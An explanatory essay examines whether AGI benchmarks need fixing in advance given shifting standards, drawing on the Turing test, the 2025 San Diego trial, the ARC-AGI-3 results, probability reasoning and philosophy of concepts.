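# Must AGI benchmarks be fixed in advance if the standard for AGI may change?

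## What is an AGI benchmark, and have the standards for AGI already changed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of abilities, unlike a program that only plays chess. Researchers and companies disagree about which abilities count, which people the AI has to match, and how to find out whether it does. An AGI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to judge whether a system is AGI or how close it is.

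The goal of AGI is about as old as computing, but the name is more recent. Its earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. The term reached AI researchers separately. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Peter Voss, another AI developer, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the term together.) Goertzel acknowledged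 that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside some very abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means. People have since defined both words in different ways.

### Four things that can stay fixed or change

Arguments about whether somebody has "moved the goalposts" for AGI tend to run four things together.

The standard is the stated requirement a system must meet to count as AGI, such as matching a well-educated adult. The benchmark is the set of tasks and the scoring rule that testers use to find out whether a system meets that standard, or how close it comes. The pass mark is the score testers set for passing the benchmark. The adjudicator is the person or body that decides whether the system has met the standard.

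In a driving test, the standard is that the learner can drive safely alone, the benchmark is a route and a list of faults, the pass mark is the largest number of faults allowed, and the adjudicator is the licensing authority. The authority can change the route because of roadworks without changing the standard. It can also make the test easier by allowing more faults on the same route. A new government could make a private firm the adjudicator without changing the rules, which might matter more than either of the other changes.

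People who argue about AGI seldom write all four down. The best-known test of machine intelligence shows what happens when they don't.

### The Turing test and its pass marks

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it by defining "think". He argued that if common usage fixed the word's meaning, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

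Under this condition, the machine does well enough if the interrogator is wrong at least as often when the machine plays as when a man plays. The required error rate is therefore not a fixed number but depends on how often the interrogator is wrong when the man plays. Later in the paper, Turing has the machine play against a man. Most people now know a simpler version, in which an interrogator questions one person and one machine and must pick out the person. If the two are indistinguishable, the interrogator can only guess and will be wrong half the time.

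In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. In the same paragraph, he predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". So Turing expected the everyday standard for "thinking" to change even as he proposed a test to stand in for it. He also varied the test. The paper describes a three-player game, but according to *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, Turing described a one-to-one version, similar to jury service, in a radio broadcast two years later.

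Other people turned the forecast into a pass mark. In June 2014, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Under the organisers' rule, a program passed if judges mistook it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations. Goostman fooled ten of the 30 judges, or 33 per cent. Ten was the minimum needed to pass, since nine would have been exactly 30 per cent.

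The computer scientist Stuart Shieber rejected the announcement two days later in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He held that a machine passes only when judges do no better than chance, and these judges had identified Goostman correctly almost 70 per cent of the time. He argued that Turing's 70 per cent was a prediction about a much easier task, and that one could make a case that ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turned its user's statements back into questions, had already fulfilled it. Still, the interpretation he rejected is a natural one. His own earlier article on the first public staging of the game in 1991, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, had described meeting Turing's figure as passing the test "at a reasonably sophisticated level". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* agrees with Shieber's later view. It treats the percentage,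 the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. It also notes that a program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, in a very small trial.

Both sides of this dispute accepted the transcripts and the standard, but they disagreed about the pass mark. Turing had never set one, so each side could claim to be following him. A professor from the University of Birmingham adjudicated the Reading event and certified the results. But an adjudicator can only apply the existing pass mark, and certifying that ten of thirty judges were fooled doesn't show that ten is enough to pass.

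### The 2025 experiment

A much more careful trial followed in 2025, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the final account of it. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 1,023 games.

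The main systems tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, both large language models (systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it). Each was tested under two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The "persona" version also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

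There were two controls, the older model GPT-4o under minimal instructions and ELIZA. ELIZA matters because a machine can reach a 50 per cent pass mark either by being convincing or because bored interrogators are clicking at random. Random clicking would also give ELIZA about 50 per cent, but the interrogators picked it in only 23 per cent of games, so they were paying attention.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over the real person, in 185 of its 254 games (73 per cent), well above chance. The table compares the overall results with Goostman's and applies both pass marks from the 2014 dispute.

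| System | Trial | Taken for the human | Passes at "more than 30%"? | Passes at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | San Diego, 5 minutes | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | San Diego, 5 minutes | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | San Diego, 5 minutes | 38% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | San Diego, 5 minutes | 36% | Yes | No |
| Eugene Goostman | Reading, 2014 | 33% | Yes | No |
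| ELIZA | San Diego, 5 minutes | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o, minimal | San Diego, 5 minutes | 21% | No | No |

Three of the seven verdicts depend on the pass mark, but the top two do not. Jones and Bergen got a similar result when they repeated the experiment with longer, fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had discontinued GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa with the persona 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for ELIZA. Machines had passed the Turing test by the stricter pass mark, under rules close to Turing's own.

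Jones and Bergen do not conclude that passing the test made GPT-4.5 an AGI, and their data give good reasons for caution. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, whereas Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. When they explained their choices, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game is best understood as a test of humanlikeness. In UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that seeing machines pass "forces us to rethink what it measures".

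The controls support the same conclusion. GPT-4o under minimal instructions did no better than ELIZA, though GPT-4o can add two numbers and summarise a paragraph and ELIZA can do neither. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent when only its instructions changed. Its knowledge and reasoning stayed the same, so the test does not mainly measure them. Testers call this a problem of validity, the degree to which a benchmark score reflects the ability it is meant to measure.

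Jones and Bergen point out, however, that although superficial tricks can make a machine lose this game, they cannot by themselves make it win, because in every round it has to seem more human than an actual human. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the models merely got lucky with slang, but it defends the result only as a measure of humanlikeness. Jones and Bergen also concede that the human witnesses might have done as well as the models if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The typical five-minute game ran to eight messages, which is too few to sample a wide range of abilities.

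So the experiment settled whether GPT-4.5 passed a particular benchmark at a particular pass mark, but not whether passing it meets any standard for AGI. No one had the authority to decide that.

### Changes since 1997

Standards and tests for machine intelligence had been changing long before this, becoming stricter in some cases and looser in others. Critics often call such changes "moving the goalposts", which here means changing the standard or the pass mark after seeing a result, in order to change the verdict. Some of the changes fit that description better than others.

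Chess is the usual example of a benchmark that changed. Turing included it among his sample questions in 1950, and for decades people treated good chess as a sign of thought. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation that whenever machines acquire an ability people had thought uniquely human, people demote it to a mechanical skill so that they can still regard themselves as distinct. The benchmark changed because people stopped accepting chess as evidence of thought, while the pass mark, beating the champion, stayed the same.

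It is harder to say whether the standard also went up. Hofstadter's account implies that it did. But according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term AGI caught on because some researchers thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games, and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. If so, the standard was always breadth, and chess was a poor test of it. Turing's paper supports this account, at least for Turing himself. He lists chess alongside arithmetic and a request for a sonnet, and recommends the question-and-answer format because it can cover almost any field of human endeavour. But some of the people impressed by chess programs before 1997 may not have had breadth in mind.

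Mitchell also describes a change in the other direction that gets far less attention. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later proposal, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that an AGI should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell says common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This changed the standard itself and made AGI easier to reach. Because the change came after the disappointing results, it is closer to moving the goalposts, as defined above, than the demotion of chess was.

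In 2023, Legg and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued publicly over whether the standard for AGI was being lowered. Legg, who had suggested the term two decades earlier, wrote on social media that AGI was not far off, by which he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus objected that this "dramatically moves the goal posts". He had earlier defined AGI as an intelligence "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and reports that Legg had accepted that definition. Marcus argued that outperforming most people does not necessarily make a machine useful. Most people are bad at multiplying large numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator just because it does better than they do. Legg wrote that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most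 humans would not pass it, which he thought only showed how much progress AI had made.

Both men were arguing about the standard, particularly the comparison class, the people against whom testers measure the machine. Legg named the typical human, while Marcus's definition mentions only "human intelligence", and it is not clear whose. A reader could therefore take Legg's sentence either as one way of making the older definition precise or as a retreat from it. Two points favour Marcus. His definition requires reliability, which Legg's leaves out. And when he offered the entrepreneur Elon Musk a bet on the arrival of AGI, two of the five tasks he listed were beyond ordinary untrained people, so he at least had more than the typical human in mind before Legg wrote. But there is little record of who agreed to what. In a 2023 post, Marcus places his exchange with Legg about eighteen months earlier,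 in 2022, while in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, an essay from early 2025, he dates the definition to May 2023.

In that essay, Marcus extends the charge to the whole industry. He complains that OpenAI described AGI in February 2023 as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", yet its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He argues that companies could in principle meet the second standard by replacing one job at a time with separate specialised programs, none of which would be general. He is right about how the two standards differ, but the difference is weaker evidence of drift, because OpenAI published the charter in 2018, five years before the wording that Marcus treats as the original. The company seems to have had two standards at once. Marcus also criticises writers who declare that existing models already are AGI, and others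 who discuss the consequences of AGI at length without defining it, though this last group has no standard that could have changed.

As with chess, critics gave up the Turing test as a benchmark after a machine had passed it, and did not change the pass mark. *Scientific American* observed in November 2025 that GPT-4.5's pass had barely made the news. A few weeks later, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that the traditional test cannot reliably detect AGI, and proposed a replacement. The main objection to the test was decades old by then, though the timing looks suspicious. People had been saying since the days of ELIZA that human judges are too easily fooled for the test to measure intelligence. Someone who held that view in 1990 and repeated it in 2026 has not changed their standard, though someone who first adopted it in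 2025 perhaps has.

Who decides whether AGI has been reached can also change. *Scientific American* reports that under the agreement OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, a panel of independent experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Before the revision, OpenAI's own declaration was enough.

Many standards for AGI exist side by side, rather than a single one that rises or falls over the years. In 2022 a contributor to an online forum on AI safety, frustrated by debates in which people talked past each other, collected eighteen candidate definitions of AGI. The easiest to meet requires only that a system beat chance on a multiple-choice test that it has not trained on. Others require it to drive a truck across the United States, write a bestseller, win a court case against a human lawyer, or replace more than half of all human jobs. The last, "Impossible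 AGI", is for people who will never accept that a machine qualifies. Several entries are Turing tests that differ only in length and choice of judges, so they are different benchmarks for something like the same standard. The contributor noticed that hardly any of the tests are ones that most living humans would pass. One commenter said that his own definition on the list was already out of date because he had written a better one.

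A person could therefore say in 2022 that AGI had arrived, or that it never would, and be right by some entry on the list. One argument against present AGI benchmarks starts from these differing standards. The people who run the benchmarks admit that the standard for AGI may change in a few years. On this argument, no present score can show whether a system is AGI, because a later standard could reverse the verdict, so testers must fix a benchmark in advance for its scores to show anything.

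## Does an expected change in the standard make today's benchmark useless?

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A benchmark is useful for judging AGI only if its result settles whether a system is AGI.
2. The standard for AGI may change, and a later standard may reverse today's verdict.
3. A verdict that a later standard may reverse settles nothing.
4. So a benchmark is useless for judging AGI if the people who run it admit that the standard may change.

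Even if the standard for AGI may change, it does not follow that testers must fix the benchmark in advance. Testers can freeze every task and the pass mark while other people change what they mean by AGI. Something like this happened when critics gave up the Turing test without changing its pass mark. If a changing standard is the problem, somebody has to keep the standard itself constant, which fixing the benchmark does not do.

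Premise 2 is hard to deny. Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI had reached AGI years ago by some older definitions but still lacked essential faculties by others. He interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. He also interviewed the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

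Taken literally, though, the argument would rule out many ordinary measurements. American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure in 2017 and may lower it again, but measuring blood pressure today is still useful.

A better version of the argument is about who changes the standard for AGI, and when. AI researchers used to stop counting a skill as a sign of intelligence once machines had mastered it, as with chess, but according to Musser the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase the boundary between people and machines. Both groups care about the verdict, and both can revise the standard after seeing the scores. Cardiologists, by contrast, do not usually choose a threshold to get a particular patient declared healthy. On this version, people who say "the standard may change" are in effect saying that they will decide whether a result counts after they have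 seen it, which is a much more serious charge.

### Dating the claim

Premise 3 is false of any claim that states its own standard. A textbook from 1990 lists Pluto as a planet. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition that excludes Pluto, but it is still true that Pluto was a planet by the usage of 1990, and nobody had to withdraw a measurement of its orbit. Likewise, "this system is AGI by the standard of 2026" is true or false whatever people mean by the word in 2036, because applying a later standard answers a different question. IEEE Spectrum makes a suggestion close to this, that the term AGI should usually come "with an asterisk, and a benchmark".

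Dating a claim about AGI is not enough, because there was no single standard in 2026. After the release of Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Knowing when they made their claims doesn't make the claims checkable. A dated claim also has to name a particular standard, such as a specific version of a published definition, and say which people it compares the machine with.

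Forecasters also put dates into their standards because work changes when machines take it over. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) says that a common threshold in forecasting is AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025. A forum post, *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, lists a similar measure, the share of "2020 cognitive tasks" that AI has automated. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machines have since taken over most of what they did. A standard of "most human work" with no year would not count this as progress, because people moved on to other jobs and those jobs now count as human work.

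An answer tied to the standard at a particular date will still disappoint someone who wanted to know, without qualification, whether AGI has arrived. What they lose depends on why they asked.

Some people ask about AGI because they fear what it might bring about, such as mass unemployment or the loss of human control. They lose very little if the standard changes, since they can ask about those outcomes directly. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggested in 2026 that people replace the term with the milestone they have in mind. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Any of these could happen whether or not anyone calls the system AGI.

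Others think that general intelligence is a real thing that the standards of 2026 describe badly, much as people once recognised gold by its colour and weight without knowing what made it gold. For them, a system could meet every one of those standards and still lack general intelligence, so a verdict based on those standards can never be final, though it might still be good evidence.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

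Suppose a tester expects people to settle eventually on one of three standards for AGI, without knowing which. The numbers below are invented.

| Future standard | Probability that people adopt it | Chance that a system that passes today's benchmark meets it | Chance that a system that fails meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |

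To find the chance that a passing system will count as AGI, the tester multiplies each standard's probability by the chance that the system meets it, and adds up the results:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.695

For a failing system the sum is:

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.056

So a system that passes is about twelve times as likely to count as AGI later as a system that fails. If the tester thought beforehand that the two results were equally likely, the starting probability was the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, about 0.38. A pass nearly doubles that probability, and a failure cuts it to less than a sixth. The result changes the probability this much even though the tester expects the standard to change and gives a one in five chance to the strict standard, which most passing systems would not meet.

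The exact choice of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as weights also matters little. Whatever weights the tester gives these three standards, the total is at least 0.20 for a passing system and at most 0.10 for a failing one. Not knowing which standard will be adopted is therefore no reason to ignore the result.

Rudolf Carnap's distinction between two senses of "confirm" shows where premise 1 goes wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if it makes the hypothesis more probable than some threshold, and incrementally if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. With a threshold of 0.95, a pass in the example does not absolutely confirm that the system is AGI, but it does make that much more probable, so it confirms it incrementally. Saying that a benchmark "settles nothing" denies only absolute confirmation,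 while calling it "useless" denies incremental confirmation as well, and nobody has given a reason for that.

In some cases, the tester would learn little or nothing from the result. The future standard might require something that the benchmark has no bearing on. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people now use "AGI" to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. If passing a set of puzzles is no guide to consciousness, the chances in the last two columns are equal and the result makes no difference. The test items might also have leaked into the system's training data, which testers call contamination. A pass would then mostly show good memory, and the chances for a passing system might drop to, say, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.01. Its total would be 0.086, barely above the 0.056 for a failing system. And if the benchmark is so easy that every system passes, the tester learns nothing from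 a pass.

All of these are faults in the benchmark or mismatches between the benchmark and the standard, and they could all occur even if the tester promised never to change anything.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, offers it as evidence of AGI but not as proof. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra is AGI. It had said when it launched the benchmark that even a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

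Contrary to premise 1, ARC Prize's benchmark was useful whatever people later decide to call AGI, because the result changed its staff's minds about how efficiently AI systems play unfamiliar games. Before the launch, they expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people to solve such a game, even when they did solve it. They tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize now says that once leading models grasp how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

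A test that can count against a hypothesis can also count for it, because the probability before the test must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If failing would lower the probability, passing must raise it, though perhaps only slightly when everyone expected a pass. So a reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge was not quite right to argue in July 2026, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper, that ARC-AGI can only ever refute the claim that a model has human-level intelligence, and that even a score of 100 per cent would be "irrelevant". The reader's better point was that companies train their models on large numbers of similar games. If so, a high score is weaker evidence of how a model copes with something really new. Researchers can investigate this concern about validity without waiting to see what "AGI"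 comes to mean.

### What people want the result for

If a probability of 0.695 is useful for some purposes and useless for others, we can't assess premise 1 until we specify a purpose. Todd makes a similar point about the word "AGI" in *Do we already have AGI?*. He lets anyone call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI, because he thinks the point of a definition is to help people pick out an important concept. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four jobs that a definition of AGI might do: adjudication, coordination, forecasting and "risk-gating", which means triggering protective action early. He argues that these jobs make different demands on a definition, and the same goes for benchmarks.

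Premise 1 looks weakest for early warning, where a benchmark result can be enough to decide what to do even if it doesn't settle whether the system is AGI. Suppose a government can take a precaution that costs 1 unit of money, and that going without it will cost 10 units if the system turns out to meet the eventual standard. The precaution is worth taking when the probability that the system will meet that standard is above 0.1, because the expected cost of going without it is then more than 1 unit. The probability is 0.695 after a pass and 0.056 after a failure, so the government should act after a pass and can wait after a failure.

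The same calculation shows when an informative benchmark doesn't help. If the possible loss without the precaution is 100 units, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.01, so the government should take it whether the system passes or fails. If the possible loss is only 1.2 units, the probability has to be above 0.83, so the government should do nothing either way. In both cases, running the benchmark would waste money. A benchmark is useful for this purpose if different results would lead to different decisions, which doesn't require a certain verdict.

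People can coordinate without an exact standard for AGI. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the debate over AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area has no sharp edge, but a family leaving Chicago can agree that they are going there and that they should drive west. If they are arguing in the car about whether they have arrived, they are probably close. On this view, a benchmark can show roughly how close AGI is even if people are unsure exactly where the boundary lies.

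Toner draws a less comfortable conclusion from a similar picture, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. From a distance, the differences between those ideas hardly mattered, and the word was useful for referring to something far more capable than a spam filter. She thinks today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others', so two people who use the word may imagine completely different things. Similarly, once the family from Chicago gets near the Bay Area, it needs a more specific destination if one passenger wants to get out in San Jose and another in Napa.

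The inference from disagreement to closeness had already appeared in a January 2025 online post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*. One commenter replied that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like, which by the same reasoning "must be upon us". The objection is fair up to a point, since people can disagree about things that are remote or will never happen. Irving's passengers, however, can see where they are and disagree only about whether to call it the Bay Area. Much of the argument about Astra is similar, because everyone can see the same test results. Still, closeness in ability doesn't imply closeness in time. Toner points out that AI's abilities have turned out to be very uneven, so years could pass between a system meeting one definition and meeting another.

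Forecasting is an intermediate case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, starts from the need to clarify what forecasters are predicting before assessing their forecasts. One definition it lists is a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A forecaster needs that wording to stay the same until the question closes, or nobody can score the forecast, but doesn't need everyone else to agree that it captures AGI. The event it describes may not be the best one to predict. The forum post on AI timelines warns that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would arrive only after the developments that deserve attention.

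The remaining function is adjudication, where somebody has to say yes or no. Aguilera Briones wants his own framework to serve this function because regulations, contracts and investments can depend on a public verdict. Premise 1 is close to true here, because a judge who has to decide whether a company has reached AGI can't answer with a number like 0.695.

Some people doubt that this purpose matters much. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's declaration that it has built AGI, under any definition, would not be "an actionable event", because reaching AGI would not mark a sudden change in AI systems' capabilities or effects. There may well be no such sudden change, but people can agree to attach consequences to a declaration, as OpenAI and Microsoft did.

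Even an adjudicator can use a standard that may later change. A driver who passed the test in 1990 keeps the licence if the authority later adds a written exam. The examiner's decision was final because it applied the rules in force at the time, whether or not those rules would last. So premise 3 fails for adjudication too, as long as everyone knows which rules apply.

### Has the word, the test or the purpose changed?

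Someone who reverses an old verdict may have changed what "AGI" means, found that the benchmark never measured what its makers thought it did, or come to want the answer for a different reason. Premise 3 does not distinguish between these cases, although they affect the old verdict quite differently.

Carnap called deliberate changes of meaning "explication". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the task as turning a "more or less inexact concept into an exact one". He asked that the new concept be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses, fruitful for further theory, and otherwise as simple as possible. The new concept can still differ from the old one, as in his example, given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of whales, which counted as fish in ordinary speech until biologists found it more useful to exclude them. Carnap also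 thought that no explication could be the correct one, and several can exist side by side for different purposes. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies his method to "intelligence" and quotes his remark that "there is no clear-cut answer" as to whether a solution to such a problem is right or wrong.

If a new standard for AGI is an explication, adopting it means that people now find another concept more useful, not that the old verdict was mistaken. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem, and people who complain about moved goalposts are often making the same objection. Carnap replied that many of the original problems came from confusions in ordinary language and would disappear once stated clearly. That reply works better for some AGI standards than for others. "Matches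 a well-educated adult" is recognisably a sharper version of what people were asking about. "Earns a certain amount of money" would be exact and simple, but it is so unlike the original idea that Strawson's objection would be fair.

Sometimes people have to extend a word because something turns up that nobody allowed for. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian-born philosopher, called this possibility "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) goes through his examples, such as a neighbour's cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this would be a strange cat or a new species. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can remove with a more accurate rule, for instance by agreeing that a man is tall from 1.835 metres up. They can't remove open texture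 this way, because nobody knows in advance where the gap will appear. The paper also discusses the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". The word caused no trouble while the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the child and the woman who brought it up could normally be presumed to be one person. Then medicine made it possible for one woman to carry a child from another woman's egg.

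"AGI" seems to have carried a similar presupposition, that a clever person's abilities come as a set. Someone who can solve hard mathematics problems can normally also remember what happened that morning. Aguilera Briones describes a psychometric study that found a "jagged" profile in leading AI models, which were strong where knowledge is dense and critically weak at storing long-term memories. The people who took up the word "AGI" in the early 2000s had not decided what to call such a system. Shapiro and Roberts write that a community can respond to a case like this by making a ruling, letting the word take on several senses, or coining new words, as people did with "gestational mother". Toner's proposal to talk about particular milestones is an example of the last option.

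Open texture is a problem for anyone who wants a standard that nobody will ever need to interpret or amend. Waismann thought that even "gold" had no definition that complete, and goldsmiths can still do their work. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for not satisfactorily separating questions about meaning from questions about what people can know. The distinction is useful for an AI system with uneven abilities. Researchers who disagree because they don't know whether it can learn a new job can test it, but another benchmark won't settle the disagreement if they agree about everything it can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

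Discovering that a test was bad, unlike changing what a word means, casts doubt on earlier verdicts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam held that words such as "gold" and "water" refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the ordinary samples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. On his view, people who called iron pyrites gold because it was yellow and shiny were wrong at the time, and chemistry later showed why. If "general intelligence" works like "gold", with human beings as the samples, a later standard might reveal that a system that passed in 2026 was never AGI.

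That would make a strong form of premise 2 true, but it would not support the conclusion. Goldsmiths tested gold with acid for centuries before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and their tests were useful because gold had a nature that they could get evidence about. It is also doubtful that general intelligence has a single nature of this kind. Shapiro and Roberts stress that how people classify things depends on what they are doing. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Putnam himself granted that which properties are "important" depends on people's interests. Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of things a system can attempt, and Bach looks at how little it has to read before it learns. Nobody has yet shown that these are signs of one underlying property.

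A benchmark can turn out to be faulty even if the standard for AGI stays the same. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on an earlier round of the ARC-AGI series, describes a new form of "overfitting", in which models do better on a benchmark because they have become adapted to that kind of test. The report concludes that this helped models solve the tasks, but that nobody could say precisely how much. The scores therefore meant less than they had seemed to, whether or not ARC Prize changed its standard for AGI. Fixing the benchmark in advance would not have protected against this, because nobody could then have altered the test to correct the fault.

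When the purpose changes, the old verdict is still correct, but people stop asking for it. A company that wanted to know whether AI could answer its customers' letters may later want to know whether AI can be trusted to run the office. Often people have different purposes at the same time, and nobody gives way. Gallie (1955) set out to explain such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. As Bowker (2026) summarises his account in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, some concepts by their nature involve endless dispute over their proper use. They express a value, are complex enough for reasonable people to weigh the parts differently, and stay open to revision. The disputants also share an original example that each claims to represent truly.

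AGI fits much of this description. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people use the term both to describe what a machine can do and to judge what counts as good behaviour in a machine, so any definition of it involves political and social values. Aguilera Briones agrees that AGI has several of the features on Gallie's list but leaves open whether the disputants share an original example. Evnine's *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (2014) treats that condition as the key to Gallie's theory. It interprets the condition through semantic externalism, the view, associated with Putnam, that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. The obvious candidate for AGI's original example is the human mind. Nearly everyone in the debate appeals to it, though they disagree about which of its features a machine would have to share.

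If Gallie's account applies even roughly, more test results will not end the dispute, and premise 2 will stay true. But fixing a benchmark in advance will not end it either, because people who weigh the parts differently will not accept that benchmark as final. The parties to a contract or a bet can still agree on a standard for their own purposes while everyone else goes on arguing.

### When no result could count as failure

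The probability example does not refute the stronger version of the argument, in which people change the standard to suit the result. The example assumed that the future standard does not depend on how the system does, so the lenient standard had a probability of 0.5 whether the system passed or failed. If people choose the standard after seeing the result, each outcome needs its own set of weights.

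Suppose a pass makes people demand more, so that the weights after a pass become 0.05 for the lenient standard, 0.15 for the middling one and 0.8 for the strict one. The chance that a passing system will count as AGI then falls from 0.695 to 0.2975, which is still about five times the chance for a failing system. Moderately raising the standard after a pass therefore makes a benchmark less informative, but not useless.

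Suppose there is no limit on how the standard may change. Someone determined that no machine will ever qualify can respond to every pass by adopting a standard the system does not meet. The system's chance of counting as AGI is then 0 whether it passes or fails. Someone determined to announce AGI can respond to every failure by adopting a standard the system does meet, which makes the chance 1 either way. In both cases the result does not affect the verdict, so the argument's conclusion is correct. Aguilera Briones makes the same point about definitions that cannot be failed.

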